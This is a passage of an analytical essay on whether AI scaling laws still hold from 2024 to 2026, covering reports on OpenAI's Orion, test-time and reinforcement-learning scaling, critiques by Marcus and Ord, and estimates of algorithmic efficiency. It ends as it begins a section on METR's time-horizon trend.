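In November 2024, news organisations reported that the newest large models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had improved less than expected. None of the three companies could easily retrain such a model to find out why. Within weeks, executives and researchers responded that scaling had not stopped, because developers could also scale the training done after the main run and the compute a model uses while it answers. Critics objected that this response used the word "scaling" for a different claim.

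### What the reports measured

The technology news site The Information first reported that OpenAI's GPT models were improving more slowly, in an article about Orion, OpenAI's next large model after GPT-4. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4*, The Information's sources said that Orion improved much less over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had over GPT-3, with gains in language tasks but no consistent gain in programming. Bloomberg followed with *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Are Struggling to Build More Advanced AI*, which NDTV republished. Its unnamed sources said that Orion fell short on coding questions it had not been trained on, that Google's next Gemini model was below internal expectations, and that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus improved on its predecessor by less than its size and cost should have produced.

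None of these accounts includes a loss, a training budget or a fitted curve. They compare the models with employees' hopes, which nobody stated in numbers, so readers cannot tell whether any result fell outside the range that a scaling law allowed. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, went further in Reuters' *OpenAI, others seek new path to smarter AI* (2024). He said, without giving figures, that gains from scaling up pre-training, the main run in which a model learns to predict vast amounts of text, had plateaued.

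*Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a summary in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Orion matched GPT-4 a quarter of the way through its training, but that the finished model improved on GPT-4 far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. The rest of the run multiplied Orion's compute by only four, whereas GPT-4 had used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3. Under the 2020 scaling law, whose exponent for compute is about −0.05, a fourfold increase cuts the loss by 7 per cent and a seventyfold increase cuts it by 19 per cent. The law therefore predicts that Orion's improvement on GPT-4 would be roughly a third as large as GPT-4's on GPT-3.

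This calculation assumes that "matched" referred to loss or to a measure that moves with it. It also treats a partly trained model as equivalent to a finished one, although learning-rate decay lowers loss further towards the end of a run. Orion's loss could still have been higher than the scaling law predicted, but the leaked comparison does not show that it was. An employee who expected another jump like the one to GPT-4 would have been disappointed even if the law had held exactly.

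The employees offered several explanations. They said that Orion had been trained on too little computer code, that synthetic text written by earlier models had made it too similar to them, and that OpenAI had not finished the later stages of training. Reuters also reported that very large runs are prone to hardware failures. All of these are auxiliary hypotheses. The shortage of code at least explains why the weakness was in programming. But the explanation came from that same weakness, so it needs a separate test, such as training smaller models on different amounts of code and comparing the results.

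In August 2026, the machine-learning researcher Beren Millidge gave a reason to take the data explanation seriously. Ordinary web text contains some mathematics and programming, so a small model that gets better at predicting the web also gets better at both. A larger model has already learned the common patterns and uses most of its extra capacity on other features of web text, such as forum styles and celebrity gossip. Its loss can keep falling as the scaling law predicts while its mathematics improves very slowly. If this is right, Orion's coding scores could have stalled even though the loss law held, and developers should have been able to raise them by changing the mixture of training text.

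### More things to scale

In *Ignite Keynote*, delivered on 19 November, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (2024), said that scaling laws "are not physical laws", only empirical observations, and that some scepticism about them was healthy. He then pointed to "the emergence of a new scaling law" for test-time compute, citing o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI had released in preview that September. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, had spoken of "a second scaling law" a month before Nadella's keynote.

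Nadella introduced the subject with Moore's law and said that AI performance was now doubling about every six months. This claim describes a trend over time and differs from the one the reports about Orion had put in doubt. In his *Bangalore AI Tour Keynote* (January 2025), he returned to pre-training and said that its scaling laws would continue to work but become harder to follow as data, models and computer systems grew.

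Others counted the new kinds of scaling differently. One person who replied to the story, in a 10 November post reproduced by Marketing AI Institute, listed two dimensions, training time and test time, and insisted that pre-training was "absolutely still a thing". The usual list has three, because o1 also went through long post-training, the training that follows the main run. For o1, this was mostly reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is adjusted towards the attempts that succeed.

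On 23 December 2024, after OpenAI had announced a stronger reasoning model called o3, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave the clearest statement of the case for new kinds of scaling. In a passage quoted by Willison (2024), he grants that scaling had hit a wall "in a very narrow sense", because larger models were gaining less on hard tests than their predecessors had, but he thought the claim was false in a larger sense. He argued that techniques like those behind o3 meant scaling was continuing, perhaps faster, and that people now also had to count the compute used after training.

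In form this resembles the first kind of rescue, adding a variable. When Kaplan and colleagues added training tokens to their formula in 2020, the resulting equation gave a loss for any combination of model size and amount of text, but nobody published an equation that gives a score for any combination of pre-training, post-training and test-time compute. Noam Brown, who worked on o1 at OpenAI, did compare two of them. He told a conference that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds had helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. No one had shown that a similar equivalence holds for language models.

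The new kinds of scaling also leave the reported shortfall unexplained. OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, an existing model, so its success doesn't explain why a much larger model had gained so little. A hypothesis that rescues a prediction has to explain the result that contradicted it, as Neptune explained the path of Uranus. Clark's argument instead replaces the prediction about pre-training, at least for hard tests, with a new claim about total compute.

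### Marcus's objection

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, regarded this as a shell game. He argued that scaling laws had attracted investment because they let a developer predict performance with reasonable precision from data, parameters and compute, whereas "scaling" now meant only "I think it will get better, not sure how much". Scaling in the earlier sense could justify a bet that "a billion dollars will buy this level of performance", while scaling in the later sense amounts to trying something and seeing what happens.

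He added that the new laws are empirical generalisations like the old one, so they too will stop holding at some point. He also said that the law for test-time compute seemed to work only for some problems, and guessed that it would work best in closed subjects such as mathematics, where developers can generate plenty of reliable practice data, and less well in open-ended ones.

Defenders can correctly reply that nobody had shown the loss law to fail. Marcus wrote that scaling with training "isn't really holding anymore", but his evidence was the same set of reports, which gave no loss measurements. He also credits the old law with more than Kaplan and colleagues claimed, since they predicted only loss. Marcus says the field gave up precise predictions of what a model could do, but it never had them.

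Some industry leaders spoke as if the scaling laws predicted ability as well as loss. Marcus quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that deep learning predictably "gets better with scale". People who invested on that understanding were relying on the broader claim about ability, so an intact loss curve does not reassure them.

Millidge, who thinks that scaling works, describes the same drift as Marcus. He says the industry has stayed committed to "scaling" since GPT-3, but what it scales has changed from parameters to compute, to the amount and quality of data, and then to reinforcement learning, length of reasoning and test-time compute. He finds clear laws only for the loss of models of different sizes on a fixed mixture of text. He is not surprised that scaling has succeeded more widely, since it is hard to see how more compute, data or parameters could fail to help "if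 designed well". Given that condition, no result could count against the claim that scaling helps, because any failure could be blamed on bad design. The claim that well-trained models follow the law can become unfalsifiable in the same way.

The heads of the laboratories were not much more specific about what would change their minds. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in November 2024 that scaling laws were "empirical regularities" and that he would bet on them continuing but was not certain. He said he watches for a new model that "doesn't get any better". A power law with an exponent of −0.05 predicts an 11 per cent cut in loss for ten times the compute. A model that cut loss by only 3 per cent would be far off the curve, but it would not fit Amodei's description because it would still be an improvement.

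### The two curves for o1

Some measurements supported the new kinds of scaling. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) plots o1's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics exam for strong high-school students in the United States, against reinforcement learning compute in one chart and test-time compute in another. Both compute axes are logarithmic and unnumbered, though each appears to cover about a hundredfold range. Accuracy rises from roughly 33 to 66 per cent on the training chart and from roughly 20 to 80 per cent on the test-time chart, and the points on each chart lie close to a straight line.

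Read as a forecast, the charts imply that each tenfold increase in compute adds about 16 points on AIME when used for reinforcement learning and about 30 when used for thinking, until the score nears its ceiling. This is more definite than predicting that scores will improve. But OpenAI published no equation and put no numbers on the axes, so outsiders could not work out what score a given amount of compute should produce. OpenAI could test the forecast itself, but others had to wait for it to publish more data points.

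Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) that straight lines on such charts are also easy to produce. He compares the o1 charts with an experiment by another team, which ran existing language models on the same problems up to thousands of times and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. That brute-force method also gave nearly straight lines between about 20 and 80 per cent of problems solved.

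To see why, suppose a model has a fixed chance of solving each question on a test in one attempt, and that across the questions these chances are spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between 1 in 10,000 and certainty. Suppose also that someone can recognise a right answer.

| Attempts per question | Share of questions solved at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11 per cent |
| 10 | 32 per cent |
| 100 | 56 per cent |
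| 1,000 | 80 per cent |
| 10,000 | 98 per cent |

Each tenfold increase in attempts adds 21 to 24 points until the score nears the ceiling, though the model reasons no better at 1,000 attempts than at one. The slope comes from how widely the questions vary in difficulty. If the model's chance of solving each question in one attempt ranged only from 1 in 100 to certainty, the first tenfold increase would add 40 points. The slope therefore depends on both the model and the test, and there is no reason to expect the same slope on another test.

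Ord guesses that o1 does better than brute force, since otherwise it would not have taken so long to develop, but he thinks the published charts give little evidence either way. To provide better evidence, a developer would have to plot its model, a brute-force method and human performance at the same costs, and show that its model has a steeper slope or levels off at a higher score.

### Later models and other tests

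The best result for the new axes comes from a chart OpenAI showed when it launched o3, which plots accuracy on another version of the AIME mathematics exam against the compute used for reinforcement learning. Compute grows by a factor of 10,000 across the chart, and the last tenfold step is the one from o1 to o3. Accuracy rises from about 26 to 88 per cent, or nearly 16 points for each tenfold increase in compute. That is close to the slope on the first chart, with different questions and a new model at the top. It is a confirmed prediction of the kind Lakatos asked for, although OpenAI made both charts and chose which test to show.

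Claims that o3 continued the other curve are weaker. *Scaling inference* presents o3's scores on competitive programming and on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, as a continuation of o1's rise on AIME with test-time compute. These are different tests, so o3's scores on them cannot extend a line fitted to AIME scores. The two models can at least be compared on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that most people find easy. Versions of o1 scored 8 to 32 per cent, and o3 scored 76 per cent with a low compute setting and 88 per cent with a high one.

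Ord points out that those two settings used more than 10 times and more than 1,000 times as much compute as the low setting of o1, so the chart does not compare the models at equal cost. The high setting cost about $3,000 for a puzzle that an untrained person would solve for $3. OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on ARC-AGI puzzles. Ord thinks the points for each model probably lie on separate lines, with o3 scoring somewhat better at the same cost. If so, the line for o1 did not predict o3's scores, and each new model needs a new fit.

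For other subjects, OpenAI's own results table supports part of Marcus's guess. It gives scores for one answer per question and for the majority choice among 64 answers. Generating many answers is another way to use more compute on each question. The science tests come from GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions.

| Test | GPT-4o, one answer | o1, one answer | o1, majority of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
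| AIME (mathematics) | 9.3 | 74.4 | 83.3 |
| GPQA, all subjects | 50.6 | 77.3 | 78.0 |
| GPQA, physics | 59.5 | 92.8 | 94.2 |
| GPQA, chemistry | 40.2 | 64.7 | 65.6 |
| GPQA, biology | 61.6 | 69.2 | 68.4 |

Sixty-four times the compute added 9 points in mathematics and almost nothing in the sciences. Physics had little room left to improve, but chemistry and biology had plenty. Voting helps only when a model gives the right answer more often than any single wrong one, so it does nothing for a question the model gets wrong in the same way every time. The result shows that the return on extra compute depends heavily on the subject, but it doesn't test the published curve, because longer reasoning might do more than voting.

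The gains from GPT-4o to o1 were also uneven, at 33 points in physics and 8 in biology. In OpenAI's blind comparisons of answers to open-ended questions, people strongly preferred o1-preview, the early version of o1, for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some natural language tasks. Anyone proposing a general law for test-time compute would have to specify in advance which tasks it covers, and on which of them longer reasoning lowers accuracy.

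### A law that holds and still delivers little

Some critics accept that the loss law holds but argue that it was never good news. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), Ord calculates that if loss falls as compute to the power −0.05, the 2020 exponent, then compute must grow as the twentieth power of the improvement. Halving the loss therefore takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. He calls this "poor but predictable scaling". The straight lines in the original plots make this hard to see because both axes are logarithmic and the vertical one covers a much shorter range.

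Ord notes that the picture is worse under the 2022 formula. With the corrected constants, the formula's floor is more than nine tenths of Chinchilla's loss, so no amount of compute could halve that loss.

Whether this return is small, however, depends on how quality is measured. Ord uses the reciprocal of loss, which is a reasonable choice but only one of several. A modest fall in loss can take a model from failing at a ten-step answer to usually getting it right, and the model's value to its users may rise faster still. Ord concludes that progress has been impressive over time but unimpressive per unit of resources, and he allows that the economic effects may scale much better than the technical scores.

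Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, draw the harsher conclusion from similar numbers that no reasonable amount of scaling will make language models reliable enough for science. They compare language models with Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates a quantity from random samples. Its error falls as the square root of the number of samples, so halving the error takes four times as many samples. With an exponent of 0.1, which they consider generous to language models, halving the loss takes about a thousand times the resources.

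The argument depends on loss standing in for error, but Coveney and Succi doubt that it does. They note that an error of zero is always desirable in a simulation, whereas pushing a language model's loss too low can make its answers worse, and that a slightly wrong prediction of the next word often doesn't matter. They call loss a "pseudo-metric". If loss is a poor guide to quality, a slow fall in loss is also poor evidence that quality improves slowly. They leave reasoning models out of their analysis because, they argue, loss is even less informative about those. Their conclusion therefore covers only pre-training, not the systems that developers were releasing by then.

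Sara Hooker makes a different criticism in *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, arguing that the relation between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing quickly. Dubach (2026) reports in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* that her examples include Llama-3 8B, which outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B, which outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5 per cent of the parameters. She also finds that smaller models tend to outperform larger ones in two years of submissions to a public leaderboard.

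The models in each pair differ in training data, methods and date, so these examples do not contradict the loss law. A small model may also have processed far more text per parameter, in which case the ratio of parameters overstates the gap in compute. Millidge thinks much of the improvement in small models comes from training text that is closer to the skills people test. The examples do show that size is not a reliable guide to a model's ability. According to Dubach, Hooker's position is that scaling laws reliably predict only the loss from pre-training, which agrees with the evidence on single tasks from 2024 and 2025.

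Hooker also sat on the panel of AI100, a Stanford University project that asks experts to assess the field every five years. *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) describes the report the panel published on 10 November 2026. The panel credits the main advances of the previous five years to scaling, the use of ever more compute and data. It finds that developers are running short of new high-quality data and that compute for the largest models costs too much. It expects the next phase to depend on better algorithms, smaller models and giving models more time to reason.

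The panel and Clark agree about much of what happened, but the panel treats more time to reason as a successor to scaling, while Clark treats it as a form of scaling. On its own, a statement that "scaling continues" or that "scaling is running out" therefore shows mainly how the speaker uses the word. Sutskever has also used the term loosely. In 2024 he called the 2010s the age of scaling, but in a later remark that appears in Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, he dated that age from 2020 to 2025.

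### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which most commentators identify as Orion. Coveney and Succi use it as their example of diminishing returns. It cost 15 to 30 times as much to use as GPT-4o, which they take as a sign of its size, and it improved on writing and empathy but not substantially on mathematics and science. But according to TBPN Digest's *Pre-training isn't dead* (2025), a summary of an interview with Jack Whitaker, GPT-4.5 performed as scaling laws predicted, and its critics had mistaken a logarithmic curve for a failure.

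Both readings could be right, because a model can lie exactly on a curve that rises slowly. But neither tests the law closely. Whitaker's comparison uses test scores, not loss, and it requires an estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute, which OpenAI has not published. Someone who estimates the compute after seeing the scores can make the result fit the law nearly as freely as someone who sets a new efficiency multiplier for each model.

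GPT-5 followed in August 2025. The research institute Epoch AI judged that OpenAI had used less training compute for it than for GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 scored higher on most tests, and the best scores in the field kept rising through 2026. GPT-5's higher scores are hard to reconcile with the view that ability follows total training compute. A regulation that ranked models by training compute would have placed GPT-5 below GPT-4.5. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), the end of growth in pre-training would have serious consequences for regulations that assume it will continue.

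GPT-5 neither supports nor undermines the old loss law, because OpenAI published no loss for GPT-5 or GPT-4.5. If anything, the law was a reason for the company to spend less on pre-training, since it predicts that ten times the compute will cut the loss by only about a tenth.

The new axes hold up somewhat better. In December 2024, when much of the press was reporting a slowdown, Clark said progress would continue through these techniques, and it did. But he forecast only the direction. Suppose someone gives rising scores a probability of 0.95 if post-training and test-time compute follow stable laws of their own, and 0.85 if most of the gains come from better data and training methods. Seeing scores rise would then raise the probability of stable laws from 0.5 to only 0.53. The slope on AIME is stronger support because it could easily have been different, though AIME covers only mathematics.

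Later statements have not been much more exact. Transformer's reporter wrote in 2026 that there was "little hard evidence" that scaling would stop working soon. In the same year, Marcus's *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* treated a remark by Altman as a retreat. Altman had said he would bet that there is a new network design that would improve on the Transformer as much as the Transformer improved on its predecessor. A person can expect such a design and still think that existing models will keep improving with scale, so the remark is weak evidence of a retreat.

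A 2025 forecast by Epoch AI could distinguish between the explanations. *How far can reasoning models scale?* estimated that compute for reasoning training had grown tenfold from o1 to o3. At that pace, it would catch up with the largest total training budgets within perhaps a year. It could then grow only as fast as those budgets, about fourfold a year. If scores depend on that compute as the AIME charts suggest, gains from reasoning training should slow noticeably at that point. If they don't, something other than compute is producing them. Outsiders cannot yet apply this test because developers rarely publish how they divide compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning.

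## 2020 to 2026: effective compute and the unexplained remainder

A law that predicts scores from training compute alone cannot explain why GPT-5 outscored GPT-4.5. Defenders can keep the law by adding algorithmic efficiency, a measure of how much a developer gets out of each operation. Physical compute multiplied by efficiency is called effective compute, and GPT-5 may have had more of it than GPT-4.5. This addition is sound if researchers measure efficiency separately from the scores it is used to explain.

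### From AlexNet to "unhobbling"

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, trained newer image-recognition networks and counted the operations each one used to reach the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. The best network of 2019 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months.

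Hernandez and Brown fixed the accuracy and measured the compute, so their estimate does not rely on a scaling law. It still depends on choices about training. Smoothing the learning-rate schedule of the newer networks often raised their measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. AlexNet reached 99.6 per cent of its final accuracy about two thirds of the way through training, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold.

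Hernandez and Brown then multiplied the gain in efficiency by the growth in physical compute. The largest training runs had grown about 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and efficiency had improved 25-fold, so they estimated that effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold. They defined effective compute as the compute developers would have needed to reach 2018 abilities by scaling up 2012 models, with more parameters, more data and some tuning but "nothing more clever than that". They called this part of their work speculative because it applies an efficiency gain measured in image recognition to systems that played games or processed language.

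Others later extended the idea to changes made after pre-training. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used the word "unhobbling" for changes that release abilities a model already has, such as letting it reason step by step or use tools. He treated these as a third source of progress, alongside physical compute and algorithmic efficiency. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, although reasoning models cost much more to run. Researchers need a scaling curve to make such a conversion, because they have to estimate how much compute would have raised the score by the same amount.

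### An equation that fits every score

Let S be a model's score, C its training compute and A its efficiency relative to an earlier model:

S = a + b log10(C × A)

On the invented test used earlier, each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, so b is 10. If a new model has 3 times the compute of its predecessor, compute alone should add 10 × log10(3), or 4.8 points. If the model gains 12 points, the other 7.2 require an A of 10^0.72, or 5.3, and its developers can say that their methods became 5.3 times as efficient. If it gains only 2 points, A is 0.53, and they can say that the run wasted nearly half its compute. Even a fall of 5 points fits, with an A of 0.11.

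A value of A calculated from the score fits any result, as separate multipliers for each model did in the earlier example, so the fit does not test the law.

A also depends on the slope. If a tenfold increase in compute added 7 points instead of 10, A would have to be about 17 to explain the 12-point gain. If it added 12 points, A would have to be only 3.3. A modest error in the slope can therefore change the apparent efficiency severalfold.

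### The remainder in economics

Economists have used a similar calculation since the 1950s. In 1957 Robert Solow divided the growth of output in the United States into three parts:

growth of output = capital's share × growth of capital + labour's share × growth of labour + remainder

In 1957, Robert Solow credited the remainder to technical change. It accounted for about seven eighths of the rise in output per hour of work between 1909 and 1949. A year earlier, Moses Abramovitz had described a similar remainder as a measure of ignorance. The remainder contains everything that the measures of capital and labor leave out, including better-educated workers and errors in counting machines. Economists have since explained part of it by measuring workers' education.

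Solow took the weights for capital and labour from the share of income each received, so he did not have to estimate them from the growth he was explaining. AI researchers have no comparable source for b and have to estimate it from the scores of models that differ only in scale.

Computer scientists used the same method before the current scaling laws existed. Hernandez and Brown describe a 2013 study in which Katja Grace estimated how much chess and Go programs gained from each doubling of hardware speed and credited all remaining improvement to software.

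### Holding the loss fixed

A better way to measure A is to fix a loss and find out how much compute different methods need to reach it. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, did this statistically, with published results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They started from the Chinchilla formula, dropped its floor, and let each parameter and each token count for more every year:

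effective N = N × e^(n(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year and n is the yearly growth rate, estimated from the data. Training tokens have a separate growth rate. Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of the formula, mainly by how well each predicted models left out of the fit. In the version they preferred, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of about 2.7 times a year, which people usually round to 3.

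This efficiency term cannot explain every failed prediction, because the same smooth trend has to fit all 231 models. But budgets grew while methods improved, so the fit has difficulty separating their effects. Extended over 2014 to 2023, the trend implies a total compute saving of about 22,000 times. Ho and colleagues note that no saving even half that large appears directly in their data.

If methods had become 22,000 times as efficient, going back to the old ones should take far more compute to reach the same loss. Gundlach and colleagues tested this in a small Transformer by swapping components one at a time, such as the optimiser and the way the network represents word order. Most swaps changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

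They also measured the combined gain over the LSTM, the standard type of network before the Transformer. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a factor of 21.7, but the measured factor was 7.9 because some improvements overlap. Adding other studies' estimates for the methods they had not tested raised the total to about 76, roughly 1/290 of the statistical estimate.

A defender of the larger figure can try to rescue it by arguing that some methods help more at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested part of this argument by training LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy loss target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. But the gap between an early and a modern Transformer hardly changed with scale.

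The Transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM supports the rescue, since that advantage could have stayed constant. The evidence for the full estimated gain is weaker. Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 2023 training budgets and found a total gain of 3,360 times, within a factor of 6.5 of the statistical estimate. But their largest Transformer had only 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation is sensitive to the LSTM's scaling exponent. They acknowledge that more thorough tuning might improve the LSTM's scaling. Poor tuning of small models distorted the 2020 scaling law in a similar way.

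Efficiency that grows with scale also makes the equation ambiguous. If A doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, each tenfold increase adds 10 × log10(20), or 13 points, just as it would if A were constant and the slope were 13. Both descriptions fit the scores equally well when all the models use the new method.

The yearly rate also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers, which use only part of the network for each token. The series becomes about 63 per cent more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, but it stays twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so its yearly gain over them is zero.

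### Inferring efficiency from test scores

Estimates based on test scores tend to be higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve that depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. It then treats capability as k times the natural logarithm of compute, plus a remainder that represents the quality of the methods.

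Estimating k requires models trained by the same recipe with different amounts of compute. Three families had enough data, Llama 1, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, excluding those trained to imitate other models, the remainder grew by 0.297 a year. Dividing by k and converting from logarithms gives e^(0.297/0.168), or about a sixfold increase each year.

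The slope k was not chosen to fit each new model, so the remainder is not completely free. But it rests on twelve models, and the families disagree:

| Family | k | Yearly efficiency gain | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5 times | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4 times | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 times | 7 to 50 |

The overall range of 1 to 50 comes from the Llama 3.1 result. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of that result but found no strong reason to exclude it. Leaving it out would have made the estimate look much more precise.

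The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025 and measures catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match an earlier model's level. For each level on an index of test scores, the analyst drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The median slope gives a gain of 16 times a year, and a subjectively weighted average gives 60. The analyst forecast a gain of 20 times for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

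Catch-up progress can be faster than progress at the frontier because later developers can copy earlier work. They may train a small model on text generated by a much larger one, and the small model's total excludes the compute used for the larger one. MIRI's estimate also includes post-training, which the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues left out, so the two figures measure different things.

### What a range of 1 to 50 allows

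The last column of this table gives each estimate in points on the invented test, where a tenfold gain in efficiency adds 10 points.

| Estimate | Basis | Yearly efficiency gain | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Fixed accuracy on photographs | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Fixed loss, extrapolated to 2023 budgets | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Trend in loss | 2.7 (1.8 to 6.4) | 4.3 (2.5 to 8.0) |
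| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined test scores | 6 (1 to 50) | 7.8 (0 to 17) |
| MIRI | Test scores, catch-up only | 16 to 60 | 12 to 17.8 |

If efficiency may grow by anything from 1 to 50 times a year, the law is consistent with any yearly gain from 0 to 17 points beyond what physical compute provides. A model released a year after its predecessor, with 3 times the compute, could gain between 4.8 and 21.8 points without contradicting it. The 12-point gain in the example is within that range but the 2-point gain is below it, so the law still rules out some results unless its defenders allow A to fall below 1.

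This range understates the uncertainty in the law's predictions, because it covers only the average rate, and individual models vary around that average. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho warns that relaxing some common assumptions could change some estimates nearly tenfold. A change that large would shift the prediction on the invented test by another 10 points.

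A developer can do much better by measuring the efficiency of its own new methods before the large run. Suppose small models reach the same loss with a third of the compute when they use the new methods. The developer then sets A at 3 and predicts that a model with 3 times the compute will gain 10 × log10(9), or 9.5 points. If identical runs vary by about 2 points, a gain of 12 would be consistent with the prediction, but a gain of 2 would fall clearly short of it. The shortfall could mean that the law is wrong, or that the compute saving doesn't carry over from small models to large ones or from loss to test scores. The developer could test the second explanation by repeating the comparison at a few intermediate sizes.

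### Better data, aimed at the tested skills

Part of what researchers call algorithmic efficiency may come from better training text. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that "algorithmic" is a misleading name for the progress that compute doesn't explain. From his experience in the field, he lists reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers as the main exception, along with a few smaller changes to networks and optimisers. He thinks better data has mattered far more than most of these.

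An experiment by Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, points the same way. They compared the effect of newer model designs, from GPT-2 to the open model OLMo-2, with that of newer text collections. The oldest collection, from 2019, held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Newer ones are far larger and better filtered. Most of the improvement came from the newer data, although Patel and Han warn against concluding that the work on models mattered little.

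The evidence from loss is less clear. Ho and colleagues could not tell whether their models needed less text because the text was better or because the methods used it better. Gundlach and colleagues did not compare text collections themselves, but they cite a comparison in which most of the older web collections differed in efficiency by at most a factor of 3. The builders of one newer collection claim a factor of 10 for theirs. These numbers also depend on the text used to measure loss.

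Whether better data belongs in A depends on what A is for. A developer who wants to know the cost of reaching a certain score should include it, because good data saves compute just as a good optimiser does. Someone who reads the score as a measure of general ability has to separate changes that probably help with most tasks, such as removing duplicate pages and spam, from changes that may help mainly with examinations, such as adding thousands of worked examination problems.

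Suppose a developer keeps compute the same, replaces some web text with worked mathematics, and gains 7 points on a mathematics test and nothing on tests of law and history. A is 5 when calculated from the mathematics score and 1 when calculated from the other two. If the developer reports only mathematics, the scaling law fits perfectly with an A of 5, and the model appears more able when it is only better prepared for the mathematics test.

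Researchers can check A without circularity by calculating it from one test and using it to predict the same model's gains on others. In the example, the value calculated from the mathematics score predicts a 7-point gain in law, and that forecast fails. If a value does predict the gains on other tests, it has support beyond the score used to calculate it.

The combined scale from 2025 gives each model a single capability number. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, that number explained about 81 per cent of the variation on average. But Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's recent Claude models did better than predicted on a test of fixing software and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse. They take this as weak evidence that the companies train for different skills.

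Agreement between tests is also less reassuring if developers aim at all of them. According to Patel and Han, the builders of some recent text collections train a program to pick the pages that will most improve a model's performance. If they measure that performance with the usual benchmarks, scores on all of them can rise together without an equal gain on other tasks. The check therefore needs at least one test that developers could not have prepared for, such as one written after they chose their data.

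## 2025 to 2026: trends over time, and which models, dates and conditions are counted

Estimating a model's effective compute requires knowing its training compute, which the largest developers rarely publish. The trends that now attract the most attention plot capability against release date instead. GPT-5 outscored GPT-4.5 with less training compute, so it fits poorly on a plot against compute but looks ordinary on a plot against release date. However, researchers have no theory for deciding where a trend over time should begin, which models to include, or under what conditions to test them.

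### METR's time horizon

The best-known of these trends comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed rating a model by its 50 per cent time horizon, the time people typically need for tasks that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

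Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers. METR pays skilled professionals to do many of them as quickly as they can and estimates the time for the rest. It then gives each model several attempts at every task and fits an S-shaped curve:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, h is the model's 50 per cent horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR estimates that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has an h of about 12 hours and an 80 per cent horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6. On that curve the model completes 94 per cent of seven-minute tasks, 80 per cent of 70-minute tasks and half of 12-hour tasks.

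The time horizons of leading models lay close to a straight line when METR plotted them on a logarithmic axis against release date, and they doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. On its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR says that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. It rejects a curve that levels off because it has seen no slowdown, and because the early part of such a curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data would greatly move the estimated ceiling. This is a good reason not to forecast a ceiling, but the same resemblance means the data cannot rule one out.

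### What the start date changes

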